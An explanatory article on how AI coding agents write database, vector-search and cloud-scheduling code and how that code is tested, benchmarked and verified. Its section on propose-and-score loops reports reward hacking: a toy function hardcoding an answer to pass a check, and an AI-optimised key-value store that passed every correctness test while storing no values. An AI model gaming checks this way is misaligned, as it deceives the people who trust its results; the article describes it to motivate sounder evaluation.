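# AI systems that write database and cloud software, and how their code is verified

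## Databases, cloud schedulers and code written by AI

A database is software for storing and querying records. A cloud scheduler is software that assigns programs to machines in a data centre. Most websites, banks and mail services depend on both kinds of software, which teams of specialists wrote by hand for decades. Large language models now write some of this code, usually as coding agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps using tools such as a compiler and a set of tests. Some of the resulting code runs faster than the experts' versions, but speed tests don't show whether it gives the right answers every time, including after a power cut.

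### One query and one job

Suppose a shop's website requests all of customer 42's orders from its database. *The Path of a Query*, a page in the manual of the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the steps that follow. The website opens a connection and sends the query as text in SQL, the standard database query language. A parser checks the grammar and turns the text into a tree. A rewriting step replaces any virtual tables in the query with the real tables behind them. The planner then looks for ways to get the answer. It could read the whole orders table, or it could use an index, a separate structure that maps each customer number to the locations of that customer's orders. The planner estimates how long each method would take and picks the one it expects to be fastest. The executor follows the plan, fetches rows from storage, sorts and combines them if the query requires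 it, and returns the result.

The query engine turns a query into steps and carries them out on stored data. Storage must also be durable, which means that data the database has confirmed as saved must survive a crash. A bad cost estimate delays the answer to a query, but an index that has lost an entry makes the answer wrong. A shop's list of orders might then be missing one, with no error message.

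A cloud scheduler handles jobs instead of queries. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the system that runs Google's applications on groups of machines, with a median of about 10,000 machines per group. When a user submits a job, Borg first checks the user's quota and rejects the job if the quota is too small. Otherwise, a central controller writes the job to a replicated record and puts its tasks in a queue, which the scheduler scans from high priority to low. For each task, the scheduler finds the machines that meet the task's requirements and have enough room, counting room it could make by evicting lower-priority work. It then scores those machines. A machine scores higher, for instance, if it already holds the program's files, or if using it spreads the job's tasks across separate power supplies. The task goes to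 the machine with the highest score, and any evicted work goes back into the queue. Starting a task typically took about 25 seconds, most of it spent installing files.

Gmail, Google Docs, web search and Google's storage systems all ran on Borg, the software that managed Google's machines. Because services are layered this way, a small error can affect many systems. The dependence also runs the other way, since the software that manages machines often keeps its own records in a database.

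*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes one such chain of failures in detail. Several copies of a program kept the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. It had checked that its set was newer only once, before it started, and that check was out of date by the time it wrote. Another copy, which was deleting old sets, then deleted this one and left the database with no address. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relied on DynamoDB and began to lose track of those servers, so customers could not start new machines. A backlog of network settings followed, then load balancers failed their health checks, and the disruption spread to call centres and sign-in pages. Engineers restored the address in under three hours,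 but the whole disruption lasted more than fourteen.

Google had a different kind of failure in June 2025. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that faulty code had gone out region by region without trouble because nothing during the rollout made it run. A policy change with blank fields later spread worldwide within seconds, triggered the fault and crashed the service everywhere. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google added that a switch for turning the feature on gradually would have exposed the problem before release. Neither company blamed AI-written code, but the two outages show the standard that such code has to meet, and that a rollout without errors proves little about code that didn't run during it.

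### Models that answer and models that write

People built machine learning into databases well before they used coding agents to write database code. The earlier form is the learned component, a trained model inside the system whose output the system uses as it runs. It is easy to confuse with a learned author, such as a coding agent. A learned author is a model that writes ordinary code, which then runs without the model.

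The best-known learned component is the learned index, which Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed as a complement to the B-tree, the usual kind of index. A B-tree lookup walks down a tree of sorted keys, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of keys. Kraska and colleagues noticed that an index over sorted records is in effect a prediction: given a key, where does its record sit? If F(key) is the share of keys that are no larger than the given one, and N is the number of keys, then

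position = F(key) × N.

If a million keys are numbered consecutively from 1,000,000, the key 1,000,009 is in tenth place, and subtracting 999,999 gives that position in one step, without a tree. Real data are less regular, so a model learns the approximate shape of F and estimates the position, and a short search around the estimate finds the record.

In the first experiments, learned indexes made lookups up to 70 percent faster than B-trees designed for modern processors and used about a tenth of the memory. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, confirmed the advantage on four real datasets for read-only data held in memory. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) also reports faster reads in Google's Bigtable, mainly because the index was smaller and there were fewer blocks to read, while the faster lookup itself mattered little.

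A poor model in a learned index slows the database but doesn't make its answers wrong, which matters for verification. The records are sorted, so a local search finds the right record even when the model predicts the wrong position.

In *GenDB* (Lao and Trummer, 2026), a language model writes the code that executes each query, fitting it to the particular data and hardware. *Bespoke OLAP* (2026) has a model build a complete engine from scratch, based on a description of one analytical workload, in minutes to a few hours and for a few dollars. The result is a synthesized engine, a query engine whose code a model generated for a given set of tables, queries or machine. Such engines often work from SQL templates, which are fixed queries with blanks for parameters such as a customer number. Because the engine doesn't have to handle any other query, it can leave out a lot of general-purpose code,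 which accounts for much of its speed.

Once a model has written this code, engineers can read it, test it or try to prove it correct, as they would any other code, and running it doesn't require calling or paying for the model. But if the model wrote a wrong line, the engine will return a wrong total every time it runs that line, and no later step will correct it.

### Propose, run, score, repeat

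Coding agents rarely get fast code right at the first attempt, so most systems run the model in a loop. A person supplies a description of the problem, an evaluator, which is a program that scores code, and often a starting program. The model proposes a new version, and the evaluator runs it on prepared inputs and returns a score, sometimes with error messages. The system stores the result, picks some of the better versions, and asks the model to improve them. This continues until the score is high enough, the budget runs out or the person stops it.

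Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly used an open-source counterpart for what they call AI-Driven Research for Systems. Each of their eleven tasks took 70 to 400 rounds and cost at most 20 dollars in model fees. At those prices, the main constraint is having a good evaluator.

The reason fits in three lines of Python:

```
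def largest(numbers):
    return 9
assert largest([4, 9, 2]) == 9
```

The first two lines are a candidate for a function that should find the largest number in a list. The third is the evaluator's only check, and it stops the program if the answer is not 9. If the evaluator also scores speed, this candidate beats every one that searches the list, because it never reads the list. The loop then keeps it, as designed, because it selects candidates by score and the score doesn't measure whether they work on other lists.

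Reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats its purpose, happens in practice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name. The new version handled six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it stored none of the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the code computed them again on request.

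A score can also mislead without any trickery, through its weights. In one task Cheng and colleagues wanted to rearrange a table so that a language model reading it could reuse more of its earlier work. The hit rate is the share of work that it can reuse, and the score was

0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + runtime).

If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from one second to almost zero adds 0.25 to the score, the same as raising the hit rate by 50 percentage points. That trade-off may be right for some users, but the formula applies it to all of them and leaves out memory use. Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to set the weights in a similar task, on load balancing.

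### Checking one small function

Here is a more honest attempt at the same function, with a real bug in it:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. This version returns 9 for the list 4, 9, 2, so it passes the earlier test. A second test, on a list whose largest number is 5, would expose the cheating version but not the bug in this one, which appears only when every number is negative. For −3 and −8, the function returns 0, which is not in the list. A test catches this if its author thinks to try a list of only negative numbers.

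Differential testing runs the same input through new code and a trusted system and compares the answers. For code that finds the largest number in a list, the trusted system can be Python's `max` function, so a computer can try thousands of random lists without anyone working out the answers by hand. Whether the test finds the bug depends on which lists are generated. If each list has ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, about one list in a thousand will be all negative and reveal the bug, and a run of a thousand lists has a 38 percent chance of missing it. If the generator produces only positive numbers, such as prices, the test will never find the bug. Differential testing also misses any mistake that the trusted system shares with the new code.

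A specification is a precise statement of what the code must do, written separately from the code. For this function, it could be that for every list with at least one number, the result is in the list and no number in the list is greater than the result. A specification doesn't catch bugs by itself, but writing this one forces a decision about the empty list, for which the function above returns 0 and `max` stops with an error.

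Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that code meets its specification on every permitted input. The function above cannot be proved correct, because 0 may not be in the list. Replacing `best = 0` with `best = numbers[0]`, the first number in the list, makes a proof possible. After each step, `best` is in the list and is at least as large as every number read so far, and by the end the function has read the whole list. This argument covers infinitely many lists, which testing cannot do. However, the proof is only as good as the specification. If the specification did not require the result to be in the list, a function that always returns infinity would be provably correct. The proof also depends on a trusted foundation, which is everything it assumes to work correctly, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. It does not show how fast the code runs.

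Differential testing is the natural first choice for query engines, because established databases can supply the answers. *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026) describes a system that, during generation, runs each program on the actual data and compares the results with those of a traditional database. This is practical because the system writes its code in advance for recurring queries. Proving correctness is harder. Cheng and colleagues point out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrarily altered query plan still gives the same answers as the original, although some changes, such as combining tables in a different order, provably preserve the answers. It may still be possible to prove one particular engine correct.

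### TPC-H

Comparing the speed of query engines requires common data and queries, which researchers very often take from TPC-H. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, maintains this benchmark. The specification, TPC (2022), defines 22 analytical queries over eight tables of generated data about an imaginary wholesale supplier. Each query is a template whose parameters change from run to run. A scale factor sets the size of the data. Scale factor 1 means about 8.7 million rows and roughly one gigabyte, and scale factor 100 means about a hundred times that. The largest permitted value is 100,000. The TPC calls comparisons between different sizes misleading and advises against extrapolating from TPC-H to other workloads.

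People gamed TPC-D, the predecessor of TPC-H, long before language models could. Boncz, Neumann and Erling recall in *TPC-H Analyzed* that in 1998 Oracle offered a million dollars to anyone who could show that Microsoft's database was not a hundred times slower on TPC-D. Oracle's product could compute results in advance and store them, which reduced the queries to little more than lookups. The TPC responded by splitting the benchmark in two and banning such stored results from TPC-H. Its rules also prohibit "benchmark specials", systems that improve the score without improving real use.

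An AI-generated engine built for TPC-H's 22 known query templates would struggle to meet the benchmark's official rules, which require a commercially available database and settings suited to unplanned queries. Researchers therefore use the data and queries without claiming official results, but they lose the rules' protection against benchmark overfitting, where speed depends on features of the test data or queries that real use would lack. In TPC-H's generated data, for example, every item ships within 121 days of its order. Code that relied on this limit could skip much of the table, but on real data it would silently omit items that shipped later. Lao and Trummer also built a second benchmark to reduce the risk that TPC-H had appeared in language models' training data.

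## Benchmark measurements of AI-written search routines

Vector search finds the stored vectors closest to a given one. A vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or picture so that similar items get nearby vectors. A photo service can turn the words "dog on a beach" into a vector and return the photos whose vectors are closest to it. The search code is short and has standard public tests, so it is a convenient target for a model that rewrites code.

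The obvious way to find the vectors nearest to a query is to compare it with every stored vector. This exact search never misses a neighbour, but it is slow. On a collection of news images, *VecDBLens* (2026) measured 13.8 queries per second for exact search and 1,898.6 for an index that kept at least 99 percent of exact search's accuracy. Most vector databases therefore search approximately. Recall measures the share of the true nearest vectors that a search returns, so a search that finds nine of the ten nearest vectors has a recall of 0.9.

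### Building and walking the graph

Many of the fastest routines store the vectors in a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. The program builds the graph by inserting the vectors one at a time. It searches the existing graph for vectors close to the new one, links the new vector to some of them and drops redundant links. *ANNLib* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for choosing which links to keep. The program skips a candidate that lies closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the new vector, because a search can probably reach the candidate through that neighbour. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), the design behind many vector databases, also places a few randomly chosen vectors in sparser upper layers, where a search can cover long distances in a few steps.

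A search of this graph keeps a list of the closest vectors it has found so far, up to a fixed number called ef. At each step, it takes the closest unexplored vector on the list, measures the distance from the query to each of that vector's neighbours, adds those neighbours to the list, and keeps only the ef closest. It stops when it has explored every vector on the list.

For example, four vectors lie on a line at 0, 6, −3 and 11, with links from 0 to 6, from 0 to −3, and from −3 to 11. The query is at 10 and the search starts at 0. With ef = 1, the search moves to 6, finds nothing closer and stops, so it misses the nearest vector, 11. With ef = 3, the list has room for −3, so the search later explores it and reaches 11. A larger ef finds more of the true neighbours but takes longer, so each routine has a curve of speed against recall instead of a single speed.

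The last step refines the candidates. Many routines search the graph with compressed vectors, then compute exact distances for the remaining candidates and sort them again. This corrects the order but can't recover a vector that the search never reached.

### How CRINN trains a model to write search code

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRINN*, trained a language model to rewrite these three modules. CRINN uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model as well as improving the stored programs, so the model becomes more likely to write code like the versions that scored well. The propose-and-score loops described earlier improve only the stored programs.

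CRINN started from GLASS, an open-source library based on HNSW. Each prompt describes one module and includes several earlier versions of it with their scores. The model must first explain why some versions are faster, then outline a plan, then write the code. CRINN picks the earlier versions at random but favours high scores, choosing a version with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/τ). A smaller τ makes this preference stronger. If τ is 0.1, a version that scored 1.42 is about 2.2 times as likely to appear as one that scored 1.34.

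The reward was harder to design because it had to be a single number. DeepReinforce's *CRINN* (2025) points out that a reward for speed alone would favour code that returns random vectors. Comparing versions at exactly the same recall doesn't work either, because ef takes only whole-number values and each version lands on different recall values. CRINN therefore runs each version with many values of ef, keeps the results with recall between 0.85 and 0.95, and uses the area under the curve of speed against recall as the reward. Code that returns random vectors never reaches that recall range, so it gets no reward.

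With an area as the score, higher speed at one recall level can still make up for lower speed at another. A version that handles 30,000 queries per second at every recall level from 0.85 to 0.95 scores 0.1 × 30,000 = 3,000. One that falls steadily from 40,000 at recall 0.85 to 24,000 at recall 0.95 scores 3,200, although it is slower for anyone who needs 0.95.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of versions of the code, typically four to eight. CRINN subtracts the group's mean reward from each version's reward and divides by the standard deviation, and training makes the above-average versions more likely. CRINN optimized graph construction first, then search, then refinement. Relative to GLASS, these stages raised throughput by an average of 22, 18 and 10 percent, respectively. Li and colleagues note that the first stage had the easiest gains, so the figures don't establish that graph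 construction matters most.

Some of the changes, such as fetching data before the search needs it, only affect how the processor handles memory. Others affect the search itself, which can now start from several points in the graph and stop early when recent steps have brought no improvement. Under the prompt, the new code must match the reference code's search quality, but changes to the search can alter which vectors a query returns. The evaluator therefore had to judge the new code by its recall instead of requiring identical output.

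### Results on six datasets

All the training rewards came from one dataset, SIFT-128, which holds a million image descriptors of 128 numbers each. Li and colleagues then ran the finished code unchanged on five other datasets. The table gives the code's throughput relative to the fastest competing library at each level of recall. A dash means no tested library reached that level.

| Dataset | Recall 0.90 | Recall 0.95 | Recall 0.99 | Recall 0.999 |
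|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-128 (image features) | +26% | +19% | +10% | +3% |
| GIST-960 (images) | +13% | +25% | +73% | – |
| MNIST-784 (handwritten digits) | +28% | +27% | +49% | +85% |
| GloVe-25 (words) | +19% | +32% | +15% | +1% |
| GloVe-100 (words) | +3% | −6% | – | – |
| NYTimes-256 (news articles) | −83% | – | – | – |

On SIFT-128 at recall 0.90, CRINN's code handled 36,876 queries per second, compared with 29,368 for the best competitor. CRINN's code led at every reported recall level on four datasets and had mixed results on GloVe-100.

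On NYTimes-256, CRINN's code handled 1,623 queries per second, against a competitor's 9,459. It was also slower than GLASS, the code it started from, and each of the three stages made it worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the distance measure is the cause, since SIFT-128 uses straight-line distance and NYTimes-256 uses angles. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe-25 also uses angles and CRINN's code won there.

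### Vector search code in 2026

Newer tests are stricter than a single speed score. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes a paper's contribution from the code published with it and gives a coding agent five hours to write a better replacement. The agent passes only if its final version beats the researchers' code on every metric and every test workload, including some it never saw. Four of the 48 tasks involve vector search or a closely related problem.

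The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58 percent of its runs, and each of the other eleven passed fewer than half. These rates cover all 48 tasks, from databases to robotics, and Mang and colleagues don't give separate results for vector search. They report that most runs that beat the researchers' code overall still failed on some metric or workload. CRINN's results on NYTimes-256 would have failed such a test.

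Models can also improve an index without writing code, as in *Better Nearest Neighbor Graph Indices via (Efficient) LLM-Guided Pruning* (2026), where a model removes links from a finished graph. These projects used different tasks, data and competitors, so their results can't be ranked against each other. As of 2026, the best agents can beat researchers' published code on many systems tasks, and CRINN's code had already beaten established search libraries on four of six datasets. Neither result shows that one AI-written routine is the fastest for vector search in general.

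### Five failures in a hundred queries

A single wrong answer shows that ordinary code has a bug. An approximate search routine, however, may miss a neighbour because of a bug or because it is designed to trade some accuracy for speed, and a single result isn't enough to determine which.

If a rewritten build step leaves 1% of vectors with no incoming links, searches that start elsewhere cannot find them, so mean recall cannot exceed about 0.99. CRINN's reward excludes results above 0.95 recall, so the fault might not affect it at all. A more direct test would use a very large ef to search for every stored vector and list any that are not returned.

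Tests can check some properties of the output exactly even when the search is approximate. *FrontierCS* (2025), the predecessor of FrontierCS 2, rejected vector search code that returned infinite distances or invalid record numbers. A test can also recompute each distance and look for duplicates. Missing neighbours still have to be measured statistically, usually by mean recall.

Two hypothetical routines each return ten vectors for each of 100 queries. Routine A finds all ten true neighbours for 95 queries and none for the other five, so its mean recall is (95 × 1 + 5 × 0)/100 = 0.95. Routine B finds all ten for 50 queries and nine for the other 50, so its mean recall is also (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.9)/100 = 0.95.

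| Measurement | Routine A | Routine B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median recall | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Lowest recall | 0 | 0.90 |
| Share of queries with recall of at least 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The median makes the worse routine look better. The lowest value shows the failures, as does the share of queries above a threshold. *Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this share as a standard measure. The threshold depends on the application.

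The example is close to real measurements. Wang and colleagues tuned two established indexes, DiskANN and ScaNN, to a mean recall of 0.9 on a widely used set of questions. DiskANN returned none of the true neighbours for 4.8 percent of queries. ScaNN had far fewer such failures, and a question-answering system that used it at recall 0.90 was as accurate as one that used DiskANN at 0.96. *ANN Search* (2026) also cites tests in which the index with the best recall was often not the best for the task it served.

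The number and kind of test queries limit what any of these measures can show. If 10,000 queries run without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for queries like those in the test. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned indexes to a mean recall of 0.99 using stored vectors as the test queries. When they sent different kinds of queries, such as text searches for images, between 51 and 99.6 percent of those queries had recall below 0.99.

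PQR-Search, the method that Loh and Lee propose, guarantees recall for each query rather than on average. The probability that a query's recall falls below a chosen target is at most a chosen δ. The method rotates all the vectors at random and stores compressed codes for them. A search computes exact distances to some nearby vectors to get a radius, then uses the codes to rule out vectors beyond it. The random rotation makes the codes' errors follow a known distribution for any data, so Loh and Lee could prove a bound on the chance of missing neighbours. A graph walk can't provide this guarantee because it never examines most of the vectors. The guarantee makes searches slower. For single queries, PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long as an HNSW index tuned to a mean recall of 0.99. On batches of queries, it was still 26 times as fast as exhaustive search.

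The proof covers the method, but the code could still implement it incorrectly. In tests with fixed data, the code missed the target 45 times in 4,176,000 trials, well below the guaranteed maximum rate. These results are good evidence that the code works on the inputs tested, but they are less general than the proof. The guarantee also holds only if whoever sends the queries doesn't know the random rotation.

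### Query plans that must return the same rows

Some searches have an exact answer. Fixed-radius search, for example, has to find every point within a given distance. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) is a case study of coding agents and this kind of search. Most database queries over ordinary tables are also exact, so a faster version must return the same rows.

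In *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling*, Erol, Hao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the companies Together AI and Bauplan had GPT-5 edit the plans for such queries. A query plan is the list of steps that a database's planner chooses. They did not change DataFusion, the open-source engine that carries out the steps.

Most bad query plans come from wrong estimates of how many rows a step will produce. In an example from Together AI's *AI for Systems* (2026), 15 percent of shows are science fiction and 8 percent feature space travel. A planner that treats the two as unrelated estimates that 1.2 percent of shows are both, but the true figure is closer to 7 percent because most shows about space travel are science fiction. A language model can account for this overlap using general knowledge, without statistics from the database.

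The system gives GPT-5 a compact text version of the plan, and the model returns a few edits, such as joining tables in a different order. DataFusion runs the edited plan, and the system builds on the candidates that work. Erol and colleagues tried 20 candidates for each of 240 queries. GPT-5 also wrote the queries, which use data from TPC-H and TPC-DS, a related benchmark with 24 tables. They timed each plan 50 times and kept the shortest time.

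The largest speedup was 4.78 times. The original plan combined sales with a table of products before it selected a single year. GPT-5 inferred that selecting one year from a calendar covering about a century would exclude most sales, so it moved that step earlier. This cut 15.1 million rows to 2.9 million before the later joins. On a different machine, the speedup was 4.05 times.

Typical gains were much smaller. Together AI describes the median speedup as 1.1 to 1.2, but the paper's results table lists 1.10 to 1.12 for TPC-H and 1.05 to 1.07 for TPC-DS, depending on the search method. Part of that gain may be timing noise, since repeated timings of the same plan typically varied by 2 to 3 percent and the system picks the fastest of many candidates. Erol and colleagues repeated the measurements on the second machine only for the 30 largest speedups in each benchmark, most of which held up.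 Finding a better plan takes longer than running the query, so the method saves time overall only for queries that run often.

To count as valid, an edited plan had to run and produce the same output as the original. This is differential testing, with the unedited plan as the trusted system. Comparing outputs was necessary because some edited plans ran without errors but returned different results. Only 40 to 50 percent of GPT-5's responses contained edits that passed.

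The check compares two plans only on particular data. A plan that wrongly dropped the condition "exclude cancelled orders" would pass on a database with no cancelled orders and fail after the first cancellation. The system asks the model to make only safe edits but doesn't prove that it has. A database could remove much of this risk by accepting only edits from a list of proven rules, but it would lose any speedup that needs a different edit.

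### From one routine to a whole database

A benchmark of one routine can show that new code is faster than old code at the same recall, on the same machine and data. The user's gain depends on the rest of the system. If a request spends 30 percent of its time on vector search, a routine with 26 percent higher throughput shortens the whole request by only about 6 percent.

CRINN's reward measures only search speed and recall, so a new graph construction module could take longer to build the graph or use more memory without lowering the reward. Mang and colleagues found a similar problem in a network hardware task, where the top-scoring circuit was the largest of those that passed because the score ignored size.

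CRINN's test datasets stay fixed, but a database's contents change. Loh and Lee tuned a conventional index to a mean recall of 0.99 and then replaced a tenth of its data five times. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5 to 22.3 percent. Databases also use search results in later steps. When Loh and Lee counted the most common tags among the results, indexes with a mean recall of 0.99 gave a different answer from exact search for up to 27 percent of queries.

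## Simulator experiments on cloud scheduling and load balancing

CRINN scored search code by running it on real vectors, but trying hundreds of scheduling policies on a working cloud would be slow, expensive and risky. Researchers usually run them in a simulator instead, a program that predicts how a system would perform under a given workload. The workload is often a trace, a recording of what happened on a real system, such as when requests arrived or when cheap machines were available. A policy is the code that makes the decisions, such as which machine gets a job.

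AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS), a research programme at Berkeley, has applied this approach to a dozen problems. Its first paper was *Barbarians at the Gate*. The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared three search programs on ten tasks. The evidence comes mostly from simulators, although Google has put a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve into production.

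### Three ways to run the search

ADRS divides the propose-and-score loop into five components: a prompt generator, a solution generator that calls the language model, an evaluator, storage, and a solution selector that chooses which earlier programs to give the model next. People spent between a few hours and a few days per task setting up the problem and the evaluator, and the running times below don't include that work.

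The three search programs, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, each keep several separate populations of candidates, called islands, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. They differ in what they show the model and which candidates they keep.

OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, shows the model one program to improve, along with a few others that scored well or work differently. It runs every new program on the full set of tests and doesn't require a program to be correct before building on it. GEPA records which program does best on each test case, so a program with a mediocre average can survive if it does best on one case. It shows the model detailed results from a few cases and runs the full tests only if the new program does better on those cases. ShinkaEvolve builds only on correct programs and favours unusual ones. Every ten rounds, it has a model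 summarize what has worked and suggest what to try next.

Cheng and colleagues tested each of the three search programs with GPT-5 and, separately, with Gemini 3 Pro, which gave six combinations for each task. Each run lasted 100 rounds and was repeated three times. None of the programs was best throughout.

### Load balancing for a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model is a language model that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts are spread across GPUs, the processors that run such models, and some experts receive many more tokens than others. A load balancer makes extra copies of the busiest experts and assigns all the copies to GPUs. The balance factor is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfect balance scores 1.

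The search started from code that the AI company DeepSeek had published. This code sorts the experts by load and puts each one on the least busy GPU that has room. It took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance factor of 0.66. Unpublished code from another leading AI lab reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds. The evaluator was a 168-line simulator that weighted balance and speed equally and used loads from chatbot conversations and maths problems.

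ShinkaEvolve's best program reached the same balance in 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the lab's code. (The paper's introduction credits OpenEvolve with this result, but the case study credits ShinkaEvolve.) The search took about five hours and cost less than 15 dollars.

The program assigns experts in a zigzag. Suppose six experts with loads of 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 have to share three GPUs. The first three experts go to GPUs 0, 1 and 2, and the next three go in reverse order, to GPUs 2, 1 and 0. Each GPU then has a load of 11. In general, with P GPUs and the experts numbered from 0 in order of falling load, expert i goes to

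GPU (i mod P) if ⌊i/P⌋ is even, and GPU (P − 1 − (i mod P)) if it is odd.

No assignment depends on an earlier one, so the computer can make all the assignments at once. The lab's code already used a zigzag. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, OpenEvolve had found the same pattern without access to that code and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve gained more by using the zigzag in several stages of the calculation.

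The zigzag uses the order of the loads but not their size. If two GPUs share experts with loads of 20, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the zigzag gives them 26 and 11, a balance factor of 0.71. DeepSeek's method gives them 22 and 15, or 0.84. Copying the busiest experts first makes such uneven loads less likely, and the two methods did equally well on the test data, though they might not on other data.

The 13-fold speedup also applies only to the balancer's own running time. It saves 18 milliseconds per rebalancing, or 0.03 percent of the time for a service that rebalances once a minute. The speedup was not typical. Over three runs, ShinkaEvolve averaged a score of 0.118 on this task with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini, slightly below the human baseline's 0.127.

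### Cheap machines and deadlines

Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60 to 90 percent less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Each interruption delays the job while a new machine starts. The task is to finish every job by its deadline as cheaply as possible, using full-price machines when necessary.

For a single region, the best published policy was Uniform Progress, which keeps each job on a steady schedule. A 10-hour job due in 20 hours should be half done after 10 hours. If the job is behind, the policy runs it on any machine it can get. Otherwise it generally uses a spot instance or waits for one. GEPA, using Gemini, found a policy that tracks how long spot instances have been lasting and waits for a more stable one if there is time. This policy saved 6 percent more than Uniform Progress on average, and 35 percent more on the best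 single trace.

The paper's introduction attributes this 35 percent to scheduling across several regions, but the case study shows that it comes from one trace in one region. *Let the Barbarians In*, a summary on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, also gives the 35 percent without the average.

Scheduling across regions is harder because prices and availability differ, and the policy must also decide when and where to move a job. Nobody had published a policy for this, so the researchers wrote a baseline. It follows Uniform Progress, but when the local region has no spot instance, it tries the other regions in turn. The evaluator replayed 106 traces, added up the cost of machines and moves, and rejected any policy that missed a deadline. Running OpenEvolve for 100 rounds with GPT-5 took about three hours and cost at most $25.

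Some early candidates cut costs so aggressively that jobs fell too far behind to catch up. The final policy, from round 63, checks the job's progress and the time left before its deadline. If the job isn't urgent, the policy looks for cheaper spot instances in other regions. If it is urgent, the policy uses a spot instance if one is available and a full-price instance otherwise.

This policy cost 17 percent less than the baseline according to the case study, but the paper's results table lists 26 percent, which was the figure in *Barbarians at the Gate*. Each of the six combinations of search program and model cut costs by an average of 12 to 14 percent over three runs. These results were much more consistent than in the single-region task, where four of the six did worse on average than Uniform Progress. But the multi-region baseline was also easier to beat, because no other team had tried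 to improve it.

### The other seven tasks

In this table, the middle column shows the best result Cheng and colleagues report, and the last column shows how many of the six combinations beat the human baseline on average.

| Task | Best reported result | Combinations ahead on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a table for a language model | Similar reuse of earlier work, 3 to 4 times as fast | 6 |
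| Transaction scheduling | 60% better than the published method, if planned in advance | 6 |
| Placing language models on GPUs | About 20% better | 6 |
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Repair score of 95%, against 86% | 6 |
| Network congestion control | Queues 49% shorter at similar throughput | 5 |
| Copying data between clouds | No improvement | 0 |
| Teams of language-model agents | Task success up from 40% to 53% | 0 |

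Transaction scheduling is the closest of these to the core of a database. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database must carry out as a unit, and transactions that use the same records may have to wait for each other. When the scheduler had to work quickly and without knowing every read and write in advance, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method, which the model had probably seen in training. When the scheduler could plan a whole batch, OpenEvolve found a new method. It compares each pair of transactions in both orders and counts the savings as votes for which should go first, then improves the resulting schedules by swapping transactions. The simulator assumes that every operation takes the same time. In a real database, a read from disk takes far longer than one from memory, so the best order could be different.

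### Glia and the crowded GPUs

OpenEvolve and similar systems learn mainly from scores, which show how well a program did but not why. *Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from MIT that investigates the cause of a program's performance before changing the code. One agent, the Researcher, reads the simulator's code, runs experiments, adds measurements and forms hypotheses. A second agent, the Supervisor, can't see the code, but it reads the Researcher's reports and asks questions when progress stalls.

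The main test used a router that distributes chatbot requests among four GPUs running the same language model. Each request takes up more GPU memory as the model writes its answer, and the answer's length isn't known in advance. If a GPU runs out of memory, it evicts the newest request, which then has to start over from the beginning.

Under the usual policy, which sends each request to the GPU with the shortest queue, requests took about 40 seconds on average. Glia tried about ten simple variations without much success, then measured where the time was going. It found that 26 percent of requests were being restarted, and that these took 48 seconds on average, compared with 37 for the rest. Spreading the load more evenly hardly helped. When the Supervisor prompted it to explain why the restarts persisted, the Researcher found that the GPUs' memory was almost always full, so any long answer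 could set off a series of evictions.

Glia's solution held requests in a central queue until a GPU had memory to spare. The first version nearly eliminated restarts, but requests waited so long that it was slower than the original policy, averaging more than 50 seconds. Adjusting the safety margin brought the average down to about 30 seconds, and serving requests with short prompts first then cut it to under 23. This version still allowed some restarts because preventing all of them took more time than it saved.

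Glia needed 20 simulations and less than two hours for the work, while a human expert needed more than 100 simulations and two weeks to reach a similar result. *Teach AI to Design Computer Systems Like a Researcher*, a blog post about the project, identifies the expert as Mohammad Alizadeh, one of Glia's authors. The post says in one place that Glia matched Alizadeh's policy and in another that Glia beat it, while the paper reports a match. A comparison with one person on one problem can't establish how much faster Glia is than experts in general.

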